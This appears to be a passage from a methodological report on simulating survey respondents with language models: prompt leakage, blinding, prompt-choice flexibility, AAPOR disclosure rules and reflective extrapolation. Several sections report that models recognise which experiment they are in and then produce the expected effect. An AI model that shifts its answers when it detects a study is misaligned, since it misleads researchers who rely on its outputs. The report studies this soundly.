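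No published study seems to have compared how real and simulated people answer the same opinionated asker. Leakage in an asker-swap test is the simulated gap minus the human gap, so without such a comparison even its direction is unknown. Suppose the simulated nurse shows the 11-point gap that models with no persona showed on abortion. If real nurses would show a 2-point gap, the leakage is 9 points. If they would show a 25-point gap, the leakage is −14 points, meaning the simulated nurse's answers shift too little with the asker's views.

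## Should the model be told what the study is testing?

Researchers usually blind the subjects of their experiments, which means hiding the study's design and purpose from them. A shopper who sees a carton of juice priced at $4 doesn't know that other shoppers saw it at $2 or $8. Blinding makes it harder for subjects to guess which answer the researcher wants. Most simulations copy the practice, with each prompt describing only one condition.

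Researchers disagree about whether to tell the model what a study is testing. Some have found that a model that isn't told fills in different circumstances for each condition, which spoils the comparison. Others have found that models often recognize the study without being told, and suspect that the models then produce the expected result.

### How a blind model changes more than the price

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price at Walmart. They asked 50 times for each product and price. They also surveyed 991 Americans, who bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. This pattern held even without the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training text.

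Gui and Toubia found a possible reason when they used other prompts to ask the model what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost and how many days the product had left before it expired. All three numbers rose with the current price. In a real experiment they couldn't, because a price that a researcher picks at random today has no effect on what someone paid last month. The model was using the price as a clue to the store and the customer. That would be reasonable with ordinary shopping data, where a high price often means that everything in the store is expensive.

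The same thing could happen in the Main Street example. Suppose the consulting firm wants to know how much cost matters, so half the prompts give the cost of the closure as $20 per household and half as $200. The nurse's description doesn't mention how well off her town is. In well-off towns, support is 70% at $20 and 60% at $200. In poorer towns, it is 50% and 30%. If half of all towns are well off, real support falls from 60% to 45% as the cost rises.

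Now suppose the model takes the cost as a clue, and puts the chance that the town is well off at 20% when the closure costs $20 and 80% when it costs $200. Its predictions are

$$0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 50 = 54 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 30 = 54.$$

The simulation shows that cost makes no difference, when it really lowers support by 15 points. All 15 points are leakage.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift and describe it in general terms. Let $L$ be the traits in the prompt, $x$ a full set of traits that the person might have, $a$ the condition and $Y$ the answer. A randomized experiment and a simulation then measure

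$$\sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid L) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid a, L).$$

In the experiment, the mix of people is the same in every condition. In the simulation, it depends on $a$.

They also propose detecting drift by asking the simulated person about something the condition could not have changed. The firm could ask the nurse whether her town is well off. If 20% of the simulated nurses say yes in one condition and 80% in the other, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) is 0.6. Without drift it would be close to zero, though usually not exactly zero in a small sample. Lin and colleagues found signs of drift in several major families of models, both open and proprietary.

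### Why a longer description is only a partial cure

Specifying what the model would otherwise guess can help, but it can also distort the simulated choices. Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curves but didn't fix them. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coke if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refused. Mentioning the rival's price in the prompt had made it the deciding factor, whereas real shoppers often don't notice that price, or they prefer one of the brands.

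Psychologists call this focalism, and it doesn't arise in the same way when researchers analyze data from people. An economist can control for a rival's price after shoppers have chosen, without affecting their choices. In a simulation, the rival's price is in the prompt when the model chooses, so it can affect the choice.

Gui and Toubia measured the trade-off by adding facts step by step. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated purchase rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. The error then mostly rose as they added measures such as financial literacy and environmental attitudes, reaching 19.3 points with all 30 facts. Lin and colleagues also found that adding traits closely related to the experiment reduced bias, while less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes increased it.

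### What happens when the prompt reveals the design

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at $8. Do you buy it?" could mean "What would this customer do if someone set the price at $8?" or "What do customers do where the price happens to be $8?" The two questions have different answers. If the prompt is the same for both, a model has to answer them the same way, so it will get at least one wrong, however capable it is.

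The proof is sound, but it has limited practical importance because a researcher running experiments only asks the question about setting the price. A model that always read the prompt that way would do well on experiments and badly on everyday sales data. Gui and Toubia's own results point in this direction. After they trained GPT-4o-mini on the human survey answers, its average error on unfamiliar types of product fell from 53 points to 13, even though the prompts were still blind.

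Revealing the design to the untrained model cut its error from 53 points to 40. The unblinded prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer would see only one price and not know about the randomization. Across a series of GPT models up to GPT-4.1, this reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%. Using the unblinded prompt for both training and testing brought the error down to 11 points. When the training data included irrelevant Amazon purchase records, the error rose to 23 points with the blind prompt but only to 12 with the unblinded one.

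However, the unblinded prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to an expert in predicting customer behavior. The improvement could come from the new role, the information about the design, or both.

It may matter a great deal whether the model predicts a study's result or plays its participants. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Bias Cascade* on 30 tasks based on classic social science experiments. When they asked the best model, GLM-5.3, to predict the direction of an effect, it was right in 92% of runs and wrong in 7%. When the same model played the participants, who didn't know the hypothesis, the simulated effect went in the right direction in 66% of runs and the wrong direction in 21%. Some of the gap may come from the model remembering famous results, and some from errors building up over several rounds of interaction. On the six social psychology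 tasks, the eight models did about equally well in both roles.

The expert prompt also produces a forecast, in Recht's sense, rather than a simulated answer, though the forecast may be a good one. If the consulting firm used this prompt, it could tell the council what a model predicts about older residents, but it would have no simulated residents to quote.

### The case for keeping the model in the dark

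Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated people should not know a study's hypothesis or design. In a much larger version of their audit, dated September 2026, they collected 576 simulations of social behavior from 350 papers, showed the instructions to six recent models and asked what each study was about. The models identified the goal in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 84% for strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but about 48% for studies of individual social cognition, which are closer to an opinion survey.

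In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, older models recognized 50.8%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies. Also, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays a participant.

To see whether such problems affect results, Zhou and colleagues reran five published simulations under stricter rules. The best-known drop came in a simulation of how fake news spreads. The original prompt told the simulated people to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Because the drop came from removing an instruction, it shows that models follow instructions, but not that they guess what a study is testing.

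A rerun of a simulation about friendship comes closer to testing this. According to balance theory, relations among three people are stable if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. In the original simulation, the model was told who liked whom and asked whether each opinion would become positive or negative. Some simulated people cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the rerun, they had to infer one another's relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

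Only about 12 points of the 26-point drop that Zhou and colleagues attribute to unawareness came when the theory was hidden. They introduced the changes one after another. Adding conversation made almost no difference, and adding varied personalities brought the drop to 14 points. Even the remaining 12 points are hard to interpret, because hiding the theory meant removing the list of who liked whom, and someone who doesn't know that two friends are enemies can't take sides. The lower figure is also not necessarily more realistic, since no human groups had the same conversations.

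The redesign did not change every result. In a simulation of how social networks grow, the overall pattern of a few people having very many friends remained.

### Recognizing an experiment is not the same as showing its effect

A model's knowledge of which experiment it is in matters only if that knowledge points to a particular answer. Two papers disagreed over whether it did in a study where simulated groups settled on shared names for things. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) reports that models can recognize the setup as a coordination game and predict how it will end, so the agreement may only reflect their training text. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the names were interchangeable, so a model that recognized the game still couldn't know which name the group should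 adopt.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tests the effect of naming an experiment directly. It runs each of five classic experiments with a prompt that names the experiment and with one that presents the same task as routine. It also compares the textbook version of each task with an invented one of the same structure. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no persona:

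| Effect | Task presented as routine | Experiment named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: repeating a group's obviously wrong answer | 0% | 83% | about a third |
| Framing: choosing the safe option less often when outcomes appear as losses | 2 points | 62 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring on known facts: 0 means ignoring a suggested number, 1 means adopting it | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Anchoring on invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.5 |
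| Sunk cost: continuing a bad project because of money already spent | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

Naming the experiment produced conformity and framing effects that were almost absent otherwise. It did not change the sunk cost effect, and anchoring depended on whether the model knew the answer. In the fifth experiment, which tested favoritism toward one's own group, the model often refused to take part, and naming the experiment changed how often it refused.

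The conformity result also varied between models. Naming the experiment had no effect on two Llama models when they had no persona. When the experiment was named and the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an agreeable persona, it conformed in 46% of trials on the textbook task but only 4% on the invented one, which suggests that it was recalling the famous study. The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B grew to 79 points on invented scenarios, so the model can't have been repeating a remembered figure, though it may have learned the general pattern that such studies are supposed to show.

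Naming the study can also work as an instruction. "You are taking part in a conformity experiment" may be enough to make a model conform, whether or not it knows the study. Giving it the wrong name would help to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of knowing the study, but that test is left for later work. Four of the paper's five experiments were also run on a single model.

Real people seem to react much less than models to being told what a study is testing, at least in surveys. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Mummolo and Peterson that telling participants the hypothesis did not change the results, in tests with more than 12,000 people. Laboratory studies may differ. Zhou and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment by Orne in which the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis.

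If people in a framing study would barely react to being told its name, nearly all of the model's 60-point shift is leakage. Yet the shift brought the model closer to people, from 48 points below the human effect to 12 above it. On conformity, telling the model the study's name took it from well below the human rate to far above it. Any improvement that comes from the model remembering a study's result won't carry over to a new question.

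### Do the two sides conflict?

In principle, the two positions don't conflict. Gui and Toubia revealed what the researcher had randomized, while Zhou and colleagues object mainly to revealing the theory or the expected result. The firm could tell the model that the cost of the closure was picked at random without mentioning that the firm hopes to show the council strong support.

The design can give away the expected result. A prompt that describes random prices for a soft drink is obviously about demand, and economics textbooks show demand falling as price rises. Describing the design could therefore have improved Gui and Toubia's results either by correcting the model's assumptions about the store or by leading it to reproduce the textbook curve. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because demand among the people they surveyed also fell as price rose.

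Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that knowing the expected result isn't always enough to produce it. They gave GLM-5.3's simulated participants the model's own prediction, which was usually correct. The overall score, the share of runs in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one, rose from 0.453 to 0.520, a difference that could be due to chance. With materials about the classic studies, it was 0.413. Paraphrasing the sentence that set up the role moved the score between 0.220 and 0.593, so a small gain after telling participants the expected result may be due to the wording of the prompt.

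The unblinded grocery prompt also told the model what the study was testing without telling the customer. This would be ideal if models could keep what they know separate from what their character knows. The experiments by Fu and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because the effects of the asker and of the character mostly added together. The expert role may make the separation easier, since the model is then predicting the customer rather than speaking as her.

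### An experiment that would decide

To find out what each kind of information does, researchers would have to vary them separately. In the Main Street example, they could randomize the cost between $20 and $200 and write four versions of the prompt:

1. **Blind.** The prompt gives one cost and nothing about the study.
2. **Design only.** It adds that the firm picked the cost at random and that each respondent sees only one figure.
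3. **Design and one hope.** It also mentions that the firm hopes to show that cost puts people off.
4. **Design and the opposite hope.** It mentions instead that the firm hopes to show that cost doesn't matter.

The researchers should paraphrase each version several ways and have the model answer both as the nurse and as an expert predicting her answer. After each answer, they would ask the model whether her town is well off, to check for drift. Real residents would also answer all four versions.

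If Gui and Toubia are right, moving from the blind prompt to the design-only prompt should bring the effect of cost closer to the real one and make the answers about the town more alike, even though the model's role stays the same. If models act out the asker's hopes, the effect of cost should differ more between the third and fourth versions than it does among real people. Both could happen. For example, cost might lower real support by 15 points in every version, while the simulated drops from the first version to the fourth are 0, 12, 30 and 2 points. Revealing the design would then have cut the error from 15 points to 3, and revealing the hope would have raised it again, to 15 points in the third version and 13 in the fourth.

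This example has the same weakness as the grocery study, because anyone would guess that a higher cost lowers support. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment on questions where people's answers were surprising, using results that no model could have seen in training. If revealing the design helps on those questions too, the model is probably reading the question correctly, and otherwise it is guessing the result.

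Zhou and colleagues suggest another check, using models such as Talkie-13B that were trained only on historical texts, which shouldn't include later experiments. Such a model couldn't reproduce a 1970s study from its training data, though it might also be poor at simulating what a retired nurse thinks today.

Testing all four versions on human residents, with 500 people at each cost, would take 4,000 people. If Mummolo and Peterson's finding holds here, residents will answer the four versions much alike, so researchers could start with only the blind version and 1,000 people.

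## How far can a designer's choice of prompt move a published result?

A researcher who has decided how much to tell the model about a study still has to choose the model, its settings, which facts to give about each simulated person and how to word the question. Each choice usually has several defensible options, and a published result normally comes from one combination.

Suppose the consulting firm in the Main Street example writes ten prompts, all neutral and all reasonable. Across prompts of this kind, simulated support for the closure averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the firm picks a prompt at random, it will report about 50%. If it reports the highest of the ten, the expected figure is

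$$50 + 1.54 \times 4 \approx 56,$$

because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A firm working for the closure's opponents could report the lowest of its ten and get about 44%. The two firms would then be 12 points apart, although neither had asked a loaded question.

This can happen without the firm intending it. A designer might try a prompt, get 47%, notice that some answers sound stiff, and rewrite the prompt until the answers look right. If the designer expects the plan to be popular, 55% may look more right than 47%. Each new prompt has about an 11% chance of reaching 55%, so the chance of getting there within ten attempts is about two in three. Adding simulated residents doesn't reduce the problem, since they all answer the same prompt.

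### How far results have moved

The 4-point spread is invented, and real spreads can be much wider. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. The real people had completed one questionnaire on whether the world is just and people get what they deserve, and another on gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. Cummins used nine models and varied their temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information they received, and whether they received all the questions at once, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time.

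Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. In the silicon samples the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a moderate negative one or none. Even small changes to the setup could shift the result. The closest match was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 with full demographic details, one question at a time and a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

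Some of this spread is chance, because a correlation calculated from 85 people is imprecise. But chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.1, and the standard deviation across the 31 usable configurations with a temperature of zero was 0.37. The human correlation is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The correlations in the silicon samples typically differed from the human correlation by 0.26, so they did about as well as a new sample of some 40 people would have.

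The configuration that most often beat the human half contained no demographic information. It could not have been simulating these particular people, so its success was probably luck. No configuration did well on every measure. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at recovering the correlation, so a designer can also favor a particular prompt by choosing the measure of success.

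Cummins then returned to the paper in which Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples. One of its studies tests whether a model reproduces the relationships among characteristics such as church attendance, ideology and vote choice. The researchers measured the association between each pair of characteristics among real people using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They repeated this with the model's answers in place of one characteristic in each pair. If the model reproduces the relationships, the two sets of associations should be similar. For GPT-3, they correlated at 0.72.

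Cummins repeated the procedure for 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations of four later models. Thirteen gave too few usable answers, partly because some models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The 0.84 is doubtful, since the best configuration with complete answers for at least 100 people reached only 0.78. The original simulation had an average error of 0.05, smaller than any of the 53, the best of which had 0.08. Nothing here suggests that Argyle and colleagues tuned their prompt, but their 0.72 came from one configuration and doesn't reliably predict what another would achieve.

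One remedy is to choose the configuration that best fits some human data, but it may fit partly by luck. Cummins chose the best configuration on half of the real people and tested it on the other half. With the 85 people, its error was 0.003 on the first half and 0.381 on the second. With the 500, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Its settings (GPT-3.5, a temperature of 1.5 and full information about each person) had done worse than most in the study of 85 people, so a configuration that works on one subject may fail on another.

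### Running all the reasonable prompts

A researcher can also run every reasonable combination of choices instead of picking one. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest, usually above a chart marking which choices produced each result. Readers can then see whether the published figure is typical or comes from one end of the range.

Crainic and colleagues applied this to partisan differences on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They set out 2,592 specifications, each combining one of six models with a persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of worked examples, and analyzed 600 of them. The expected partisan difference appeared in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third. Both figures are well above the threshold of about 49% that they derived by random permutation, so a designer would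 have struggled to make the difference disappear.

They used eta squared to measure how much each choice mattered. For one choice, such as the model, let $\bar x_k$ be the average result for option $k$, $n_k$ the number of results that used it, and $\bar x$ the average of all the results $x_i$. Then

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar x_k - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

Eta squared is the share of all the variation in results that goes with a given design choice. On gun control, it was 0.160 for question framing and 0.065 for the model, the next most important choice, so framing accounted for about two and a half times as much variance. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. If the results on gun control had a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages for the different framings would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the averages for the different models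 about 2.5.

Eta squared depends on which options the researcher includes. Adding one small, erratic model would raise the share of variance attributed to the choice of model, and adding a heavily loaded question would raise the share attributed to framing. The ranking could therefore change with a different set of prompts.

The paper's summary also reports that simulated partisan gaps exceed the real ones "by 1.71 to 2.17" on well-posed questions, without giving a unit. These figures are almost certainly ratios, because the researchers add that the confidence intervals exclude 1, which means "no difference" for a ratio (for a difference in points it would be 0). So if real Democrats and Republicans were 30 points apart, simulated ones would be about 51 to 65 points apart. The direction of the gap stayed the same across prompts but its size was wrong, and averaging over many prompts would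 not remove an exaggeration that most of them share.

Other findings even reverse direction. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed the humanlike effect and present them as a robustness check. The check would look convincing because readers would not know about the models left out.

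A specification curve has a similar gap, since it covers only the options on the researcher's list. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) argues that prompt comparisons in general find the best of a small, arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. If every prompt on the list describes the nurse as worried about traffic, the whole curve will lean toward closing Main Street.

### A significance test that allows for paraphrases

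Companies often use simulated people to compare two messages, and careful ones write several paraphrases of each so that the result doesn't depend on a single wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found that the usual statistical tests give far too many false alarms when several paraphrases are used.

Researchers wrote 50 paraphrases of a sentence about wanting to buy sneakers, split them into two groups and had simulated shoppers respond to both. Both groups describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should give a significant result only 5% of the time. In the worst cases, two common tests did so more than 80% of the time. These were the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each version, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for how strongly they prefer it.

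Both tests treat every persona as an independent source of evidence. But if one paraphrase says "trainers" instead of "sneakers", it may push nearly all the personas in the same direction, so even a thousand of them agreeing would mostly show the effect of that word. Suppose each paraphrase shifts the result by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five paraphrases of each message, the two averages will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, however many personas answer. The usual tests treat this uncertainty as if it shrinks toward zero as the company adds personas.

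Helm and Priebe's test counts paraphrases instead of personas:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B. For pair $j$, calculate $d_j$, the difference in the share saying yes, averaged over all the personas.
2. Average the differences over the $M$ pairs to get $T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j d_j$.
3. Give each $d_j$ a random plus or minus sign, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
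4. Take as the p-value the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as $T$.

If the messages are equally appealing, each difference is as likely to favor A as B, so flipping its sign changes nothing important. Because of this symmetry, when there is no real difference the test gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, however strongly a paraphrase moves the personas together. The paper's equations give both messages the same paraphrase effect, which would cancel out of the difference. The problem arises when each message has its own paraphrases, as in the sneaker experiment. On the sneaker data, the test worked as intended with 50 personas and was slightly too conservative with 10.

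The test needs at least six pairs of paraphrases to reach the 5% level. Five pairs allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns of signs. Even if all five differences favor A, the all-plus and all-minus patterns are both as extreme as the real result, so the p-value can't go below 2/32, or 0.0625, no matter how large the effect is or how many personas answer. The paper's theorem that enough personas will reveal any real difference with any number of paraphrases therefore can't be right at the 5% level. In Helm and Priebe's own results, spending a given budget on more paraphrases also gives more power than repeating the same ones.

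The test's 5% limit on false positives applies to one planned comparison on one model. In a comparison of sneakers with boots on ten models, the size and even the direction of the preference depended on the model, including within a single family. A company that ran ten independent comparisons with no real difference behind any of them would have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). If it published only that result, the finding would be false even though the test had worked as designed.

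### Human surveys have the same freedom

Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that researchers who study people also make many choices. Question wording alone can move real answers by 20 points, and researchers must also choose how to analyze those answers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analyzed one international survey of real people in 4,392 ways to find out how immigration relates to support for welfare. Some analyses gave a positive effect and others a negative one, and no single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones.

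This freedom has already done damage in psychology. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro, who cites these figures, attributes much of the problem to flexible, often undisclosed choices.

A pollster who wanted the best of ten wordings would have to pay for ten samples of people, while another run of a simulation takes seconds and costs pennies. In the immigration example, the data stayed the same, so a skeptic could obtain the survey and repeat the analyses, but a simulation's designer can replace the data with each new prompt. The discarded runs may leave no trace outside the designer's own account, whereas a real survey involves panel companies, interviewers and invoices.

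Low cost also makes checking easier. Anyone with the prompt can paraphrase it and run it again for a few dollars, which nobody can do with a national survey. Horton and colleagues, quoted by Vaccaro, doubt the benefit of preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes preregistration necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions researchers could try. Reviewers with deadlines rarely test other prompts, and published code reproduces only the version the researchers kept.

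### What the profession now requires

In 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, changed its rules to deal with simulated answers. Its Executive Council approved the revision unanimously in the spring, and the members adopted it in June (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*, 2026). According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), the revision also ends the fixed five-year review cycle because AI is changing the field too quickly.

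*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) counts only human beings as participants and respondents, which excludes silicon responses, digital twins and other generated answers. A study of public opinion that includes such answers must label them as AI-generated. AAPOR members should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI, because those words imply that the data come mainly from people. Under this rule, the "Maternal Health Poll" that Heartland Forward published in March would need a different name, though the Code binds only AAPOR's members and their chapters.

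When members release results, they must also name the sponsor, give the number of human responses, describe how they generated any AI responses, and explain what the AI did and at which steps researchers checked it. The Code also requires them to disclose the exact wording of questions, any context likely to influence the answers, and instructions to interviewers and chatbots. A persona prompt seems to fall under that requirement, but the item on generated responses requires only an account of how researchers produced them, so a company could argue that a summary is enough.

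In the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses they consider. They recommend rewording prompts and swapping models to see whether the conclusions hold. Their required disclosures resemble those in the Code. They also list voluntary disclosures, which cover the model version, settings, number of runs and prompts, and they urge journals to require these for publication.

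Even the voluntary tier accepts a "high-level, plausibly abstracted" description where a researcher can't share the exact prompt. Researchers who use a vendor's product and don't know its prompt or model can say so instead. The report's sample statement for a study of 500 synthetic responses includes the product's name, a general description of its method, and a note that researchers reviewed the output and that no margin of error is possible. A company could follow this example closely without revealing any of its prompt.

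### Would disclosure expose a tuned prompt?

Publishing exact prompts would reveal the bias in some of them. If the firm had told the model that it hoped to show the council strong support, anyone reading the prompt would see the problem, but a summary such as "we asked simulated residents for their views" would hide it.

A prompt chosen from ten neutral ones is harder to catch, because nothing in it looks wrong. The Code has no item on discarded prompts or runs. It forbids members from *knowingly* choosing methods that give misleading conclusions, but a designer who stopped rewriting when the answers looked realistic may not know that the chosen prompt is misleading.

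Some researchers voluntarily report how they developed their prompts. *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, the supplement to a 2024 study of simulated survey answers, begins by describing how the researchers arrived at their final prompt by trial and error. Vaccaro's proposed preregistration form would make such reporting routine by asking researchers to record how many versions of the prompt they had tried, which models they had tested and whether early results had shaped their hypotheses. Researchers could still make false statements on the form, but shared logs might expose them. Crainic and colleagues also propose a reporting standard for prompts.

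A skeptic who has the exact prompt and the same version of the model can check a firm's published result even without knowing what other prompts the firm tried. Suppose the firm publishes 56%, and a local newspaper writes 30 paraphrases of its prompt that average 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. About one in 15 prompts written without aiming for a high result would still score as high as the firm's, so the newspaper couldn't prove that the firm had searched for one. It could, however, report 50% as the better estimate of what the model predicts. If the firm had also disclosed that it chose the highest of ten results, and how widely they varied, readers could have subtracted about 6 points themselves.

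## Can a simulation show what a person would think after reflection?

A poll can't check what a person would think after reflection, because the person has usually never done that reflection. The idea that a machine might work it out anyway comes from the old AI safety problem of deciding which goals to give an AI far more capable than its builders.

### A procedure instead of a list of values

Any list of values that designers write today will contain their mistakes, and a powerful AI might make those mistakes permanent. With indirect normativity, the designers instead give the AI a procedure for finding out what people would value on reflection, and the AI acts on the result.

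*Positive Alignment* (2026) counts AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an early version of this idea. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. The proposed AI would extrapolate in this way for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up longer together.

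Yudkowsky defines three quantities for judging how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. For example, the best possible prediction may be that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps leading to it were. People would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, agree with one at a medium distance only after long education and argument, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

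When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem open, calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. He sets a stricter limit for people, who should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He argues that people are bad at this kind of prediction and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should, in his view, accept the friend's decision.

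Yudkowsky also says that the programmers who write the procedure deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same machine. They can't expect the atheist to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and then see that they should take the same advice. But Yudkowsky admits that programmers can't remove themselves entirely. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes, and somebody has to define what counts as a volition.

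*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) compares Yudkowsky's process to the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The comparison obscures a difference that matters for simulation, because in Yudkowsky's process a machine works out how the adjusting would end instead of the person doing it.

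### What a language model predicts when asked for a considered answer

Yudkowsky's AI might start from a complete readout of Fred's brain, whereas a simulated respondent starts from about a page of description. Oleg Trott, in the online post *Alignment*, still proposes using a very good language model. It would be told to do what a person chosen by the AI's builder, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. Trott argues that a smarter model would understand this phrase better, and that the model would have no reward it could increase by manipulating people.

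A reader objected that a base model would write whatever text was likely to come after such a prompt on the internet, rather than follow the instruction. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", for example, it would write fiction, because no real prompt factory has published its notes, and a better model would assign fiction a higher probability. The reader accepted that prediction works for familiar material, such as a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because most published versions are correct, but argued that it fails for the blueprints of a fusion power plant, which nobody yet knows how to build.

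Trott replied that one could just as well describe humans as clumps of molecules obeying physical laws. The reader answered that an exact simulation of those molecules would still show a person picking an apple, while an exact prediction of internet text shows only what people post.

Reflective verdicts fall somewhere between the primes and the power plant. Many people have written about how they changed their minds, but they are a biased sample of those who reflected. Suppose that one livestock farmer in ten changes his mind after thinking hard about how he keeps his animals, and that those who do are nine times as likely to write about it. The share of published reflections that report a change is then

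$$\frac{0.1 \times 9}{0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

A perfect predictor of text would give a reflective farmer a 50% chance of changing his mind, when the true chance is 10%. The phrase "after careful reflection" would produce leakage even without a reading list or any hint of what the asker wants.

Most simulations use models with assistant training, which follow instructions, so the objection applies to them less directly. But developers can't train a model to predict correctly what people would conclude after reflection without knowing some of those conclusions, and raters can judge only whether the reflection sounds convincing.

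Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether models can predict what changes a particular person's mind, which is one part of the skill. They used ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change it. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, where one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. New material tended to persuade the real posters, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. When the models judged as outside observers instead, all eight became harder to persuade.

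Some of these errors are unavoidable because a poster's mood or patience doesn't appear in the text. But two reasonable ways of asking about the same person and argument gave different answers.

### A hog farmer and two reading lists

An invented example shows where the asker's choices affect a simulation. A persona prompt describes a 58-year-old man in Iowa who keeps 2,000 sows on a farm his grandfather started. The simulated farmer is asked whether the law should ban crates too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn around in. When given nothing to read first, he supports a ban in 30% of runs.

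An animal welfare charity and a pork producers' association each add a reading list to their own prompt. Both prompts end with the same words: "You have read the evidence and thought about it carefully for a month. What do you conclude?"

| The charity's list | The association's list |
|---|---|
| A study of bar-biting and other repetitive behavior in crated sows | A study of injuries when sows fight in group pens |
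| A veterinarian's report on sores and muscle loss | An accountant's estimate of the cost of converting a barn |
| An essay by a farmer who gave up crates and stayed in business | An interview with a farmer who sold his farm after his state banned crates |
| A philosopher's argument that animal suffering counts as much as human suffering | An essay on what a farmer owes his family and workers |

Suppose every item on both lists is accurate. The farmer supports the ban in 70% of runs after the charity's list and in 15% after the association's. Each organization can then, without lying, publish its result as what a hog farmer concludes "after careful reflection".

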